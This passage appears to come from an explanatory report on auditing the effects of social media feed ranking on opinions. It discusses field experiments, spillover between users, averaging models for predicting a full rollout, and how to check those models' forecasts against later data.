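The full design needs a map of who follows whom, logs of the posts people saw, and control over the feeds of whole communities. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to field experiments, describes how opaque rankings and a lack of data make a feed's effects hard to evaluate from outside. The Digital Services Act's rules on data access could help an auditor get the logs, but the auditor would still need the platform's cooperation to change the feeds.

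Without that cooperation, an auditor could recruit volunteers, reorder their feeds with a browser extension and ask them each week for a list of the accounts they follow. This would test the predictions about dose, distance and switching off, though only on computers and mostly for people who aren't connected to one another. Measuring spillover as well would require recruiting connected groups, which *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

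### Why a plain experiment may not be enough

An auditor who only wants to know whether the feed had some effect on the users in a randomised experiment needs no theory of how opinions form.

Regulators usually want to know about longer periods and whole platforms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare a social network to a power grid. If demand surges at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If it surges at many, the whole grid fails, including the substations where demand did not surge. An experiment that compared the two groups of substations would find little difference in either case, and researchers might conclude that demand does not cause blackouts. Comparing larger units over longer periods would help, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues also recommend simulations.

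An auditor can use an averaging model to predict the effect of a full rollout from a partial experiment. Subtracting the two equations in the spillover example gives a difference between treated and untreated users of c(1 − m). The auditor measures this difference as 0.044 and the average shift, m, as 0.111, so c = 0.044/0.889 = 0.05. With half the users treated, anchoring is a = 0.5c(1 − m)/m = 0.2. The predicted shift under a full rollout, which the auditor did not observe, is c/(a + c) = 0.2. The calculation requires communities without the ranked feed, since otherwise the auditor could not tell how much of the average shift came from outside news.

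When communities are well isolated, the model adds little to this part of the audit, because the fully treated communities already show the effect of a full rollout. It adds more when users hear many opinions from outside their community. For example, if only 40% of the friends' opinions that users hear come from their own community, even a fully treated community settles at 0.142, and the auditor needs a model to estimate the full-rollout value of 0.2.

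The model matters most for longer periods. With the same weights and a full rollout, extending a straight line through the first three rounds predicts that users will have closed 77% of the gap after 20 rounds. The model's earlier predictions were 20% with anchoring and 64% without it.

Karrer and colleagues, who ran such experiments at Facebook, consider the ability to estimate the full effect a great advantage of models. But they left models out of their standard analysis because even experts find them hard to validate, and a badly specified model can be dramatically wrong.

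More encouragingly, Tan, Shirani and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of a full rollout from changes in average outcomes over time, without knowing the network. Their paper, *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments*, used two field experiments on a service platform, with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants. For all three outcomes in both experiments, their estimates had the same sign as estimates that used the network. In the first experiment, a simple comparison that ignored spillover had the opposite sign on every outcome. However, the true effects are unknown, and the outcomes were not opinions. Tan and colleagues also warn that the method may fail if the network changes quickly, as it might when a feed leads people to follow new accounts.

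Pisani and colleagues used their model of Italian Twitter to simulate giving a chronological feed to different shares of users. When every user had the chronological feed in the simulation, users retweeted a wider variety of accounts and audiences became less separated in every month studied. Individual-level experiments are not designed to detect these changes, and no experiment has tested the forecast.

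The proposed audit could test the model's forecasts. The auditor would estimate the model's weights from the first eight weeks of data in communities where at most half the users had the ranked feed. Before looking at the remaining data, the auditor would predict opinions in the communities where all users had the feed, both in week 20 and ten weeks after the feed stopped. If those predictions were no better than a straight line through the early results, the auditor would have no reason to trust the model's forecasts for a whole platform over several years.
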